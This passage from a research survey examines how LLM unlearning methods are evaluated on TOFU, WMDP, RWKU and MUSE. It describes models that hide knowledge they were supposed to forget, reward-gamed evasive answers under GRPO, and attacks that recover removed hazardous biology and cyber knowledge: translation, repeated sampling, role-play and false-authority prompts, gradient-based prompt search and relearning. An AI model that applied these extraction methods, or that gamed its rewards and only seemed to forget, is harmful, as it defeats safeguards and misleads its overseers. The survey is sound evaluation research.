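An experiment on multiple-choice questions includes the control that these scores lack. Thaker and colleagues took MMLU questions, which a model unlearned on WMDP should still answer, and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's unlearning data. They dropped questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The right answer remained and the new option was usually absurd, so the questions should have become easier, if anything, and for the original Zephyr model they generally did. But the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% in college biology. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than chance in every subject they reported.

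The likely reason is RMU's training objective, which trains the model to scramble its activations on text like the forget set. A virus's name among the options seems to be enough to trigger this, so the model in effect has a filter built into its weights.

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a list of technical terms in place of the single virus name. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a smaller drop than before. Accuracy went from 57.8% to 58.5% for gradient ascent and from 57.5% to 56.8% for NPO. They suggest that these two methods had made the forbidden terms improbable, so a wrong option containing one would be easier to reject. The swap therefore reveals a weakness of RMU and similar methods, but a model that passes this test may still have suppressed its knowledge in some other way.

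### Training on the test questions

A method can pass a benchmark without a filter if researchers train on the questions they later use for scoring. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training, comes with a separate test set, but Thaker and colleagues found two papers in which researchers claimed successful unlearning based on results on the examples they had trained on. Thaker and colleagues blame the researchers and reviewers for this, though they also want every benchmark to hold some questions back.

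The case is less clear-cut for benchmarks that don't specify exactly what the model should forget. RWKU supplies only a celebrity's name, so the test questions define which facts belong to the target and which to its neighbours, and a method's designer has little else to aim at. Thaker and colleagues also doubt that a method can always succeed on both sets of questions, since facts about a person are hard to separate from facts about that person's surroundings.

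WMDP has a similar problem with virology. RMU's near-chance score in the subject counts against it, because virology is part of MMLU and the model is supposed to keep it. But a model never trained on dangerous biology papers might also know less virology. Without a retrained model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the loss is damage and how much is successful forgetting. A method that keeps the virology score high does better on the benchmark in either case, and a filter can do that easily.

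### Satisfying the formula

A method can also do well by changing the wording of the model's answers, without recognising any questions. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at what unlearned models wrote when they scored well on TOFU. They used a small Llama model and the 10% split.

Gradient ascent produced the first kind of failure. When asked about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents, the model repeatedly wrote "always". The probability of the stored answer and the ROUGE score both fell to zero, the best possible values if lower is better. The output doesn't reveal the information, but no user would want such a model, and a model retrained without the data would have answered in a sentence.

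NPO's failure looks more like a normal answer. The original model learned that Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning with NPO, it wrote "She mainly writes in English." The new answer still gives the fact, but the probability of the stored answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE fell from 1.00 to 0.20. ROUGE is low because the new sentence shares only "writes", "in" and "English" with the fourteen-word original.

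The truth ratio was less misleading. Li, Wang and colleagues report it as 1 − R, where a lower value is supposed to mean better forgetting, and it fell only from 0.63 to 0.34. At 0.34, R is 0.66, so the model still assigned the wrong answers only about two-thirds the probability of the reworded right one.

English is an easy guess for a model that has never heard of the author, so this example proves little by itself. Li, Wang and colleagues also made a broader, more convincing comparison, in which another language model judged how similar in meaning the new answers were to the original ones. The NPO model's answers were considerably closer to the originals than the retrained model's, and nearly as close as the original model's own most likely alternative answers, many of which would be paraphrases.

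The explanation that Li, Wang and colleagues offer, which they call the squeezing effect, follows from the arithmetic of probabilities. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the logits could move independently, a step of gradient ascent with step size η would change them as follows:

- forgotten token: −η × (1 − its probability)
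- any other token: +η × its probability

When training makes one token less likely, the tokens that were already likely gain the most. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the stored answer, 0.09 to a paraphrase and 0.01 to a false answer. If training lowers the stored answer to 0.10 and the other two keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to 0.81. In practice it would rise further, because likelier alternatives gain more than their proportional share at each step.

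Li, Wang and colleagues tracked these probabilities during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the likely alternatives at first became more probable. Gradient ascent then wrecked the model, paraphrases included. NPO's updates are gentler, and the paraphrases stayed probable. The stability that makes NPO attractive therefore also helps preserve the supposedly forgotten facts in other wordings. They propose penalising the model's own most confident answers along with the stored one.

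This is possible because a metric compares the output with one reference sentence and counts any departure from it as forgetting. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) checks on WMDP whether unlearned models admit that they no longer know something. One test adds "I don't know" as a fifth option. Models unlearned with methods based on gradient ascent often chose it and so looked honest, but the paper attributes this to a strong aversion to the letters A to D, which had labelled the answers before, so they picked the only option with a different label.

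### Rewards that teach evasion

Reinforcement learning makes the gap between a score and its purpose easy to see, because the researcher defines the score and training then reinforces whatever raises it. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) compared four rewards while keeping the training procedure fixed. They wanted Qwen2.5 chat models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters to forget ten of RWKU's celebrities, including Karl Marx, Bruce Lee and Serena Williams.

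The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model write eight answers to each question and gives each answer a reward. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The four rewards were:

- **Word list:** 1 if the answer contains no forbidden word or phrase, and 0 otherwise. Call this F.
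- **Anti-refusal:** 0.4F + 0.6NF, where N is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is not a refusal. A refusal with no forbidden words still earns about 0.4, while a clean answer that doesn't refuse can earn 1.
- **Rubric:** 0 for a refusal. Otherwise a language model judges the answer, which earns 0 if it gives away facts about the person and 1 if it says something useful about the wider subject without doing so. Other faults earn values in between.
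- **Refusal:** 1 − N, so that the model earns most by refusing. This was a deliberate contrast with the others.

Balbastre and colleagues asked each model 60 questions not used in its training, and another language model labelled the answers. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's median results over the ten celebrities. An answer can have several labels, and the last column also counts answers that change the subject.

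| Reward | Useful on the wider subject | Reveals facts about the person | Refuses or avoids the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 60.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| Anti-refusal | 95.0% | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| Rubric | 98.3% | 1.7% | 82.5% |
| Refusal | 6.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

All four rewards lowered RWKU's forget score, which counts as success. The median drop was 0.32 with the word list, 0.26 with the refusal reward and 0.22 with the anti-refusal reward. So the model that revealed facts in about a third of its answers had a better median score than the one that revealed almost nothing. The ranges across celebrities overlap, and each condition had only one training run, so the order could easily change. But RWKU's scores don't distinguish these behaviours. For some celebrities, the score barely moved even though the model's answers changed a lot.

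Some answers earned reward in ways nobody had planned. A small model trained with the anti-refusal reward answered a question about Marx and the Industrial Revolution with several paragraphs of apology, citing its programming and an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security". The classifier didn't count this as a refusal. When asked how Marlon Brando's method acting had influenced film, a larger model trained to refuse replied "This method is transformative", which the classifier counted as a refusal.

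The rubric reward produced the best behaviour, but some of its successes were odd too. Asked which martial art Bruce Lee had created, one model wrote a rambling essay on taekwondo, karate films and exercise routines, and earned the full reward. Such a response withholds the answer, but it is not evidence that the model has forgotten it. Balbastre and colleagues state that they measured behaviour, not deletion from the weights.

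The study also shows that researchers may end up with evasion even when they reward something better, because GRPO can only strengthen answers that the model already produces sometimes. If all eight answers name the person, they all earn zero reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Starting from the ordinary chat model, the 7-billion-parameter model learned nothing from the rubric reward for any of the ten celebrities. The reward worked only after a short warm-up on examples that changed the subject. A refusal is short and easy to produce by chance, and the smallest models, when trained on the word list, refused or avoided nearly every question.

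### When blocking the output is enough

Thaker and colleagues broke several filters, but they still say that filters can be extremely effective in practice and shouldn't be ruled out of benchmarks. If a company runs a model on its own servers and wants it to stop discussing a private individual, blocking the output may be enough.

Liu and colleagues openly make this case, assuming that users can send prompts and see outputs but can't reach the weights. They aim for "weak unlearning", which means matching the outputs of a retrained model. ECO therefore corrupts the prompt instead of returning an apology, which a retrained model would be unlikely to give. Liu and colleagues also stress speed, because a leak can do harm as long as it stays open. Training a small classifier takes the same effort whether the main model has one billion parameters or hundreds of billions, and the filter needn't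 damage the model's other abilities.

It is debatable whether a filter should imitate a retrained model, since that model may invent answers. Answering "I don't know" is safer in that respect, but Hu and colleagues point out that a standard refusal can reveal that somebody asked for the information to be removed.

Like any filter, ECO protects a model only while its weights stay private, and Liu and colleagues didn't design it to withstand determined attackers. For example, their classifier reads only a limited stretch of each prompt, so a user could hide a forbidden question between long passages of harmless text. Checking the prompt one stretch at a time would block that attack, but the model would still contain the knowledge, and a different attack might extract it.

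## Do the scores hold when the questions change?

A benchmark usually asks each question in one wording and records one answer. Researchers can test a model more thoroughly, without changing its weights, by rewording the questions, sampling many answers to each, or writing prompts designed to extract the information it was meant to forget. If an unlearned model then states a specific fact that it couldn't have guessed or taken from the prompt, the fact must still be in its weights. Much of the published evidence is weaker, because researchers also count answers that a model without the information might give.

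### Rewording and worked examples

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B after unlearning with RMU or LLMU. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent that penalises drift from the original model on retain data. They kept versions that scored below 20% on the forget questions and still did reasonably well elsewhere. They translated the questions, replaced technical terms with everyday words, or put five answered questions from an exam subject such as law or physics before each one.

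Accuracy reportedly rose more than tenfold in some cases. The table shows Llama's results on WMDP, using the change that worked best for each model.

| Method and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right when it answered, before | Right when it answered, after | Original model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, biology | 3.0% | 37.4% | 59.4% | 48.6% | 71.0% |
| LLMU, cybersecurity | 1.0% | 17.8% | 51.4% | 46.8% | 46.6% |
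| RMU, biology | 10.8% | 21.3% | 29.6% | 30.4% | 71.0% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 6.0% | 16.4% | 33.6% | 27.4% | 46.6% |

The tenfold rises start from scores near zero because the models often gave no answer, which counts as wrong. Dividing the first column by the third shows that the LLMU model answered only about 5% of the biology questions in English. In Hindi, it answered about 77% and got nearly half of the ones it answered right. Guessing would get 25% right, so LLMU had clearly left much of the knowledge in place, and translation mainly got the model to answer again.

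The case against RMU is much weaker, since its models were right only 27% to 34% of the time when they did answer. Five of the twelve combinations of model, method and subject stayed below 25% accuracy even after the most effective change. That change also differed between models, ranging from Telugu translation to worked examples in physics, so some of the gains may be luck.

Worked examples had much less effect in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, where Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya tested five methods on WMDP. With examples in the prompt, most of their models scored close to 25% on biology. Four quite different models scored exactly 24.74% with at least one kind of example, which is what would happen if they all picked the same letter for every question. A model that always picks the same letter gets the same score whether or not it has the knowledge.

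ELM (erasure of language memory), which trains a model to write about the forbidden topic as a novice would, was the exception. On Zephyr, examples from ordinary biology exams raised the ELM model's accuracy from 26.6% to 55.8%, compared with 65.9% for the original model.

A question can also avoid the forgotten name altogether. *ShadowBench* (2026) includes such indirect questions, all of which the original models answered correctly. After unlearning with three common methods, Qwen3-8B still answered 58% to 69% of them correctly. But its accuracy also fell, to between 74% and 77%, on the benchmark's sanity-check questions, which it should have kept answering. Its accuracy on the forgotten subjects was therefore only 5 to 18 points lower than on the material it was meant to retain. For Llama-3-8B with NPO, the two scores were 35.0% and 36.5%, which looks like general damage.

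### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually sample instead, so they sometimes produce a less probable token. The temperature setting controls how evenly probability is spread across tokens, and top-p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. A user who asks often enough may therefore get an answer that greedy decoding never produces.

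Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk. They draw k answers to a question, score each from 0 to 1 by how much it reveals, and take the highest score:

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)

If every answer simply reveals the fact or doesn't, and each does so with probability p, this becomes

leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In one of their examples, a model that had supposedly unlearned some news articles gave the correct price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50, in two of 500 samples, so p is 0.4%. The chance of seeing the right price at least once in 128 answers is therefore 1 − 0.996¹²⁸, or about 40%. The main obstacle was the first correct digit. Once the model had produced the start of the price by chance, it assigned increasingly high probability to the rest.

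To estimate the metric, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 answers per question. If c of them leak, the estimate is

1 − C(200 − c, k) ÷ C(200, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no leak. This wastes less data than drawing k answers once and recording the worst.

The next table gives their results for a small Llama model on TOFU's 10% split, with temperature and top-p both set to 1. They used a separate language model to check whether each answer implied the correct one.

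| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The retrained model's results weaken that claim considerably. This model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it answered 62% of the questions correctly within 128 tries. Many TOFU questions, such as those about an author's gender or genre, have few plausible answers, so a model that guesses repeatedly will get them right. The same thing happened with the news articles. When asked for the new number of a Polish bus route formerly numbered 666, the retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 samples.

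NPO's excess over the retrained model is therefore about 12 points, not 74. The original model's excess is 26 points, so NPO closed only a little over half the gap. The control is even more important for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random among four options will pick the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the forget set. They treat its near-zero score as success, which is reasonable if the aim is to stop the model from giving those answers, but not if the aim is to remove the data's influence. If a model almost never gives the right answer where a model that never saw the data would often guess it, it must be avoiding either that answer or the question. RULE also looks for leaks on the same TOFU questions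 later used to evaluate it, so its score could reflect benchmark overfitting.

Averages can hide these changes. Under greedy decoding, the NPO model leaked on 19% of questions. With sampling, the average leak rate per answer was almost the same, at 20.5%. But questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding now leaked 10.7% of the time, while those that had leaked did so less consistently.

### Text that resembles the forget set

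Users also ask questions that only partly overlap with the forget set. Hu and colleagues paired forget questions with retain questions, but scored only the retained answers and did not check whether the combined prompt brought back the forgotten ones. *SEPS*, by Jeung, Yoon and No, scores both forgetting and retention in one prompt.

Copyright holders may want a model to lose what it inferred from a book as well as the book's sentences. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, test for this with surrogate text, which they build in three steps:

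1. They train the original model further on the forget set, to see which other sentences this makes more likely.
2. They repeatedly reword each forget-set sentence. They favour wordings that the further-trained model prefers, and push the embedding of the whole sentence away from those of the forget set.
3. They keep fluent sentences that the extra training made clearly more likely and that lie far from their 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set.

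They then applied NPO and RMU to three language models and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic comments and WMDP's biology texts. Across seven common metrics, the average scores for the forget set and its surrogate differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1% of cases, and the surrogate usually looked less forgotten.

This is good evidence that a score on the forget set doesn't necessarily carry over to related text, but the 61.1% isn't a rate for ordinary related text, because Jia and colleagues searched for sentences on which the metrics were likely to disagree. They also had no retrained model for comparison, and some of the same sentences might have scored as familiar on that model too.

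Their opening example has that problem. They trained a model on twelve novels and the fan fiction about them, then unlearned one novel. Fan-fiction sentences with embeddings further from the novel looked less forgotten. But a model retrained without the novel would still have been trained on the fan fiction, so the result is not necessarily a failure if the goal is to remove the novel's influence.

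In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied near-duplicates in the training data. For their language experiments, they added 50 paraphrases of each target question and answer to the data, then unlearned only the target. The models could still answer the paraphrased questions fairly well. In their image experiments, even retraining from scratch without the target image didn't prevent reconstruction of a close likeness, because similar images remained in the data.

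Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that retraining from scratch also falls short of the definition of unlearning. That is hard to accept for influence removal, where success is defined as matching the retrained model. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues take the opposite view that knowledge shared by the forget and retain data must remain, and their benchmark checks that methods preserve it. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues have identified a real obstacle to knowledge removal, since someone who wants to remove a fact has to find every document that contains it.

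Another of their experiments is stronger evidence against the methods. This time they used the paraphrases only as test questions and left them out of the fine-tuning data, so the models couldn't have learned the answers from them. The unlearned models still scored higher after fine-tuning than before. The comparison isn't perfect, because fine-tuning also teaches a model the style of the answers, and that alone can raise a score based on shared wording.

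### Harmless questions nearby

Changing the questions can also show that a method removed too much. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, on topics close to those of WMDP's hazardous questions. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, and other language models checked the biology ones.

After RMU, Zephyr's accuracy on the harmless biology questions fell from 98% to 47%, but its average on MMLU fell by only about one point and its score on MMLU's biology subjects by three. ELM similarly reduced Llama's accuracy on the harmless cybersecurity questions from 97% to 38%. Most MMLU questions have nothing to do with viruses or hacking, so such losses barely change the average.

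The new questions may be easier than the expert level their authors describe, since two fairly small models answered almost all of them correctly before unlearning. If so, the losses look worse, because the models lost knowledge of things that were easy for them before.

The ELM version of Zephyr scored 28% on the harmless biology questions, but 93% when the prompt began with worked examples of the same kind. So ELM had suppressed harmless knowledge too, without erasing it. Chew and colleagues found comparable side effects in a model that handles images and text, where unlearning under many untuned settings damaged the knowledge it was supposed to preserve as much as the target.

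### Prompts designed to extract the answer

Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, stress-tested models. They first compared six methods on TOFU, using one 3-billion-parameter Llama model. NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO change the model's weights, and AltPO adds training on plausible alternative answers. The other two methods change the input. SPUL adds a short learned sequence of vectors, and ICUL adds examples that include a wrong answer to the forget question.

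The researchers then attacked the four weight-changing methods on the smallest split. A second language model wrote eight kinds of prompts, including role-play, false claims of authority and requests to complete a text, and rewrote any that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

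| Method | Forget quality, 1% split | Forget quality, 5% split | Forget quality, 10% split | Successful attacks, 1% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not attacked |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not attacked |
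| No unlearning | | | | 87.5% |

Three methods scored above 0.91 for forget quality on every split, but attacks on them succeeded nearly as often as attacks on the model without unlearning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a gap between appearing to forget and resisting recovery.

Some of the leaked answers are too specific to guess, so the information was still in the weights. The AltPO model correctly stated that an invented author had won the Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model reproduced a long sentence about another author's parents word for word. The paper's main example is less convincing. The SimNPO model said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which it could have guessed from the name.

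It is much harder to say how often real leaks occurred. One of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. In one disagreement, the judge gave 0.739 to a response that named the wrong jobs for both of an author's parents, higher than the 0.629 it gave the NPO model's word-for-word answer. In another, a full disclosure scored 0.190, just below the threshold.

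Gupta and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE. This offers little reassurance, because ROUGE is high when the wording is similar, even if the fact is wrong. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, an answer scores 0.8 despite giving an author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction.

The most serious gap is that Gupta and colleagues didn't attack a retrained model. Such a model would probably invent jobs for the parents, just as the unlearned model did, and the judge might count that as a leak. It would also guess some answers correctly, especially since the attacker could try again after a failure. The attack's success rate on a retrained model is therefore well above zero and could be high. Without that rate, the 72.8% for NPO can't show how much NPO failed to remove.

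There is no success rate for the plain English questions either. The nearest equivalent is a "direct" prompt, which asks the model to answer from its training data and succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. The more elaborate prompts did little better, at 90% or below in all but one case. So the models may have been revealing answers to fairly ordinary questions, or the judge may have counted too many answers as successes across all the prompts. Multiple-choice prompts did worst, succeeding 45% to 70% of the time.

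The test also used only 40 questions about two authors, too few for a high forget quality to mean much. Because of the cost, Gupta and colleagues attacked none of the models from the larger splits.

They separately translated the 40 questions into seven languages, without adversarial wording. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. This figure isn't comparable with the others, because here a leak meant a ROUGE score above 0.3. If the model replied in the language of the question and the reference stayed in English, even a full disclosure could score close to zero. That could explain why the leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Doshi and Stickland's multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a letter, and translation was among their most effective tests.

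*RUB* (2025) makes the missing comparison for image classifiers by attacking both retrained and unlearned models. The attacks assume full access to the models before and after unlearning. Retrained models resisted them better than unlearned ones did, which rules out the possibility that the attacks succeed equally well on any model. That possibility remains open for the Llama experiments.

A control also guards against prompts that contain the answer. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya tried an attack tool in which one language model writes prompts for another, but the prompts sometimes stated the answer. After they fixed that, the tool added background sentences that hinted at the right option, so they dropped it from their results.

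### Attacks that use the weights

The attacks that Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya kept include two that use only conversation and one that requires the model's weights. That one uses the model's gradients to search for text that, placed before a question, makes the model answer it. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B in biology. The original model scored 69.1% on the hazardous questions and 100% on the harmless ones.

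| Method | Hazardous questions, asked plainly | Better of two conversational attacks | Search using the weights | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.0% | 25.7% | 28.1% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 25.9% | 49.1% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 25.3% | 54.2% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 60.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO look equally good on plain questions, but the search recovered most of the knowledge SimNPO had hidden and almost none from RMU. It recovered even more from OrthoGrad, which adjusts each forgetting step to interfere less with the retain data. Guessing on four-option questions would give about 25% accuracy, so models that reached 60% still held much of the knowledge.

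RMU's result is harder to interpret because this model also scored 26% on harmless biology, and its MMLU average had dropped from 60% to 40%. A model that can no longer answer any biology questions will resist an attack whether or not the hazardous facts remain in its weights. RMU did better on Zephyr, where MMLU hardly changed and the strongest attack raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.4%. But this shows only that three attacks extracted little from the model, and OrthoGrad would also have passed if the researchers had run only the two conversational attacks.

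## Can the facts be recovered, and does recovery prove they were never removed?

Prompts recovered little from Zephyr after RMU, but anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. A relearning test trains the model briefly and checks whether the forgotten information returns faster than a model that never had it would learn it. Similarly, someone who spoke French as a child may relearn it in weeks, while a beginner would need years, which suggests that they never lost some of their French.

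Relearning tests need to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the information and gets the same extra training. Any language model can learn a fact from examples, so a model that answers correctly after training on the forget set may have learned the answers again. Deeb and Roger object to earlier relearning tests on this ground. Those tests counted the training steps or examples a model needed, but without a baseline nobody could say what count would show that the information was gone.

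In an experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained two models to copy the outputs of a reference model that had never seen the forget data. One copy started from a model that had learned the unwanted material, the other from random weights. The researchers then trained all three models on the forget set for 500 steps. The first copy learned the material much faster than the reference model, although their outputs had matched closely before this training. The copy that started from random weights took about as long as the reference model. A benchmark that compares outputs would have passed both copies. This is good evidence that the old training still influenced the first copy's weights, but it doesn't show that any particular fact was still there, because general skills left over from that training could also speed up learning.

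### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a test for particular facts that avoids teaching the answers again:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another, such as the year Pac-Man came out and the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain.
2. Split them at random into two groups, T and V.
3. Apply the unlearning method to both groups.
4. Train the unlearned model on T only.
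5. Measure its accuracy on V.

Training on the facts in T can't teach the model the facts in V. But if unlearning has only taught the model to avoid such facts, training on T may undo that avoidance, and the model will then answer questions about V correctly again too.

They used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts that it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. The sets were dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. V had 157 questions and T had 628. They ran unlearning on plain sentences stating the facts, but retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by disrupting a single format. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more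 than 5%.

The result is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) ÷ (original model's accuracy on V after training on T)

The original model gets the same training because practice with the question format might raise its score too. Suppose the original model then answers 120 of the 157 questions correctly and the unlearned model answers 108. The recovery rate is 108/120, or 90%. Random guessing among four options would get about 39 right, for a recovery rate of 33%. Subtracting those 39 from both scores lowers the recovery rate from 90% to 85%.

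For facts learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. The measured accuracies have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, too small to change the conclusion. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr model that RMU's creators released. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) also reports substantial recovery after retraining a smaller Llama model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and testing it on the rest.

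Deeb and Roger also checked that the test works when the facts are certainly present. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half. They required the model to keep answering correctly about other people's birthdays, so it couldn't refuse all birthday questions. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on T brought the forgotten ones back to 83%.

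The test can therefore uncover facts hidden in a model person by person, at least in this artificial case. But it might miss facts hidden separately in different parts of a network, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, so a high recovery rate is much more informative than a low one.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

The result changed when the facts came from fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birth years for randomly generated people, then ran the same test. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

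A recovery rate below 35% is close to complete failure for the attack. A control model that had never learned the birthdays reached a best accuracy of 31.2% on V after training on T. Guessing would give 25%, and the best of many runs will usually be a little higher. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the unlearned models did little better than this control.

An earlier draft of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining did recover the information. A few names had accidentally appeared in the data more than once with different birthdays. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger removed them, and the result reversed. To their credit, they explain this in the paper. The reversal shows how much a relearning test can depend on a few faulty items.

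The difference matters for TOFU and MUSE, which also add the forget data by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial, easily reversed changes to a model. That would explain why success on TOFU might not carry over to facts learned in pretraining, as Maini and colleagues warned. Success on TOFU would therefore be little evidence that a method can remove knowledge of biology, though failure would still be a bad sign.

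This is based on one dataset, though, and random birthdays differ from historical dates in other ways. They are unrelated to anything else the model has learned, and they appear in its training data in only a few forms. Either difference could explain the result, in which case the stage of training would matter less than how closely a fact is connected to the others the model has learned.

### Recovery from text without the answers

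In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker who has none of the forgotten facts can recover them by retraining the model on related text, and called the result benign relearning. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten TOFU authors, then retrained it on text about those authors that omitted one particular book by each. When asked for another famous book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the unlearned model had answered "Tensor Law". After retraining, it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan". The attack recovered more than 70% of the omitted titles when the unlearning had been brief, but longer unlearning made recovery harder. Longer retraining didn't always raise the success rate, and on TOFU it fell after about 40 steps.

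Their most convincing experiment used an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel. After making sure that a Llama model had memorised the excerpt, they applied unlearning and then retrained the model on general facts about the three main characters. They tested it by having it continue 15 passages, each from a 40-word opening. The average ROUGE score, where 1 means a perfect match, was 0.84 for the original model. Gradient ascent lowered it to 0.19, and retraining raised it to 0.78. With NPO, the score was 0.03 after unlearning and 0.72 after retraining. A model could not learn 40 consecutive words of a novel from a description of its characters, so the text must still have been in the weights.

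The same researchers' result on WMDP is harder to interpret. They retrained unlearned models on public articles and general background about 15 of the benchmark's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, then asked them 70 questions without the answer options. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr's average rating fell from 5.92 to 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent, then rose to 6.2 after retraining. But the unlearned model often wrote broken text, and the ratings reflected fluency and relevance as well as correctness, so some of the rise probably came from the model writing coherently again. A model that had never learned the hazardous material might also have scored well above 1.27.

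A toy experiment suggests why benign relearning works. Hu, Fu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together. They then applied unlearning until the model no longer produced the pair, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". After 17 steps of retraining, the model followed "Anthony" with "Mark" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names improbable but had left much of the association between them.

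### Similar sentences can matter more than similar topics

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that text on the same topic as the forgotten facts loses most of its advantage in restoring them when models train on each dataset for the same number of steps. On the Harry Potter questions, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as passages about wizards. BLUR's creators had concluded that on-topic text brings back forgotten facts most easily, but the on-topic datasets in that comparison were often larger, so the models trained on them for more steps.

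They then tested the effects of topic and sentence form separately. A Llama model had to forget the full names of ten TOFU authors and was then retrained on one of two groups of questions. One group asked for other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The other asked for the full names of different authors, which the model was supposed to remember anyway. When the unlearning consisted of 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on other facts about the same authors recovered none of the forgotten names, while retraining on different authors' names soon brought them back.

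This is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. The successful questions contained none of the missing names, so the recovery can't have come from relearning the names during the test. Only the unsuccessful questions contained them, in sentences such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City".

Yoon, Hong and colleagues explain the recovery by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. All the answers in the forget set share the template, so unlearning suppressed the template more than the individual names. Retraining on other authors restored the template, and the names returned with it. When the researchers paraphrased the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return. Paraphrasing therefore defeats this attack, but another kind of retraining might still recover the names.

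### Recovery by rounding the weights

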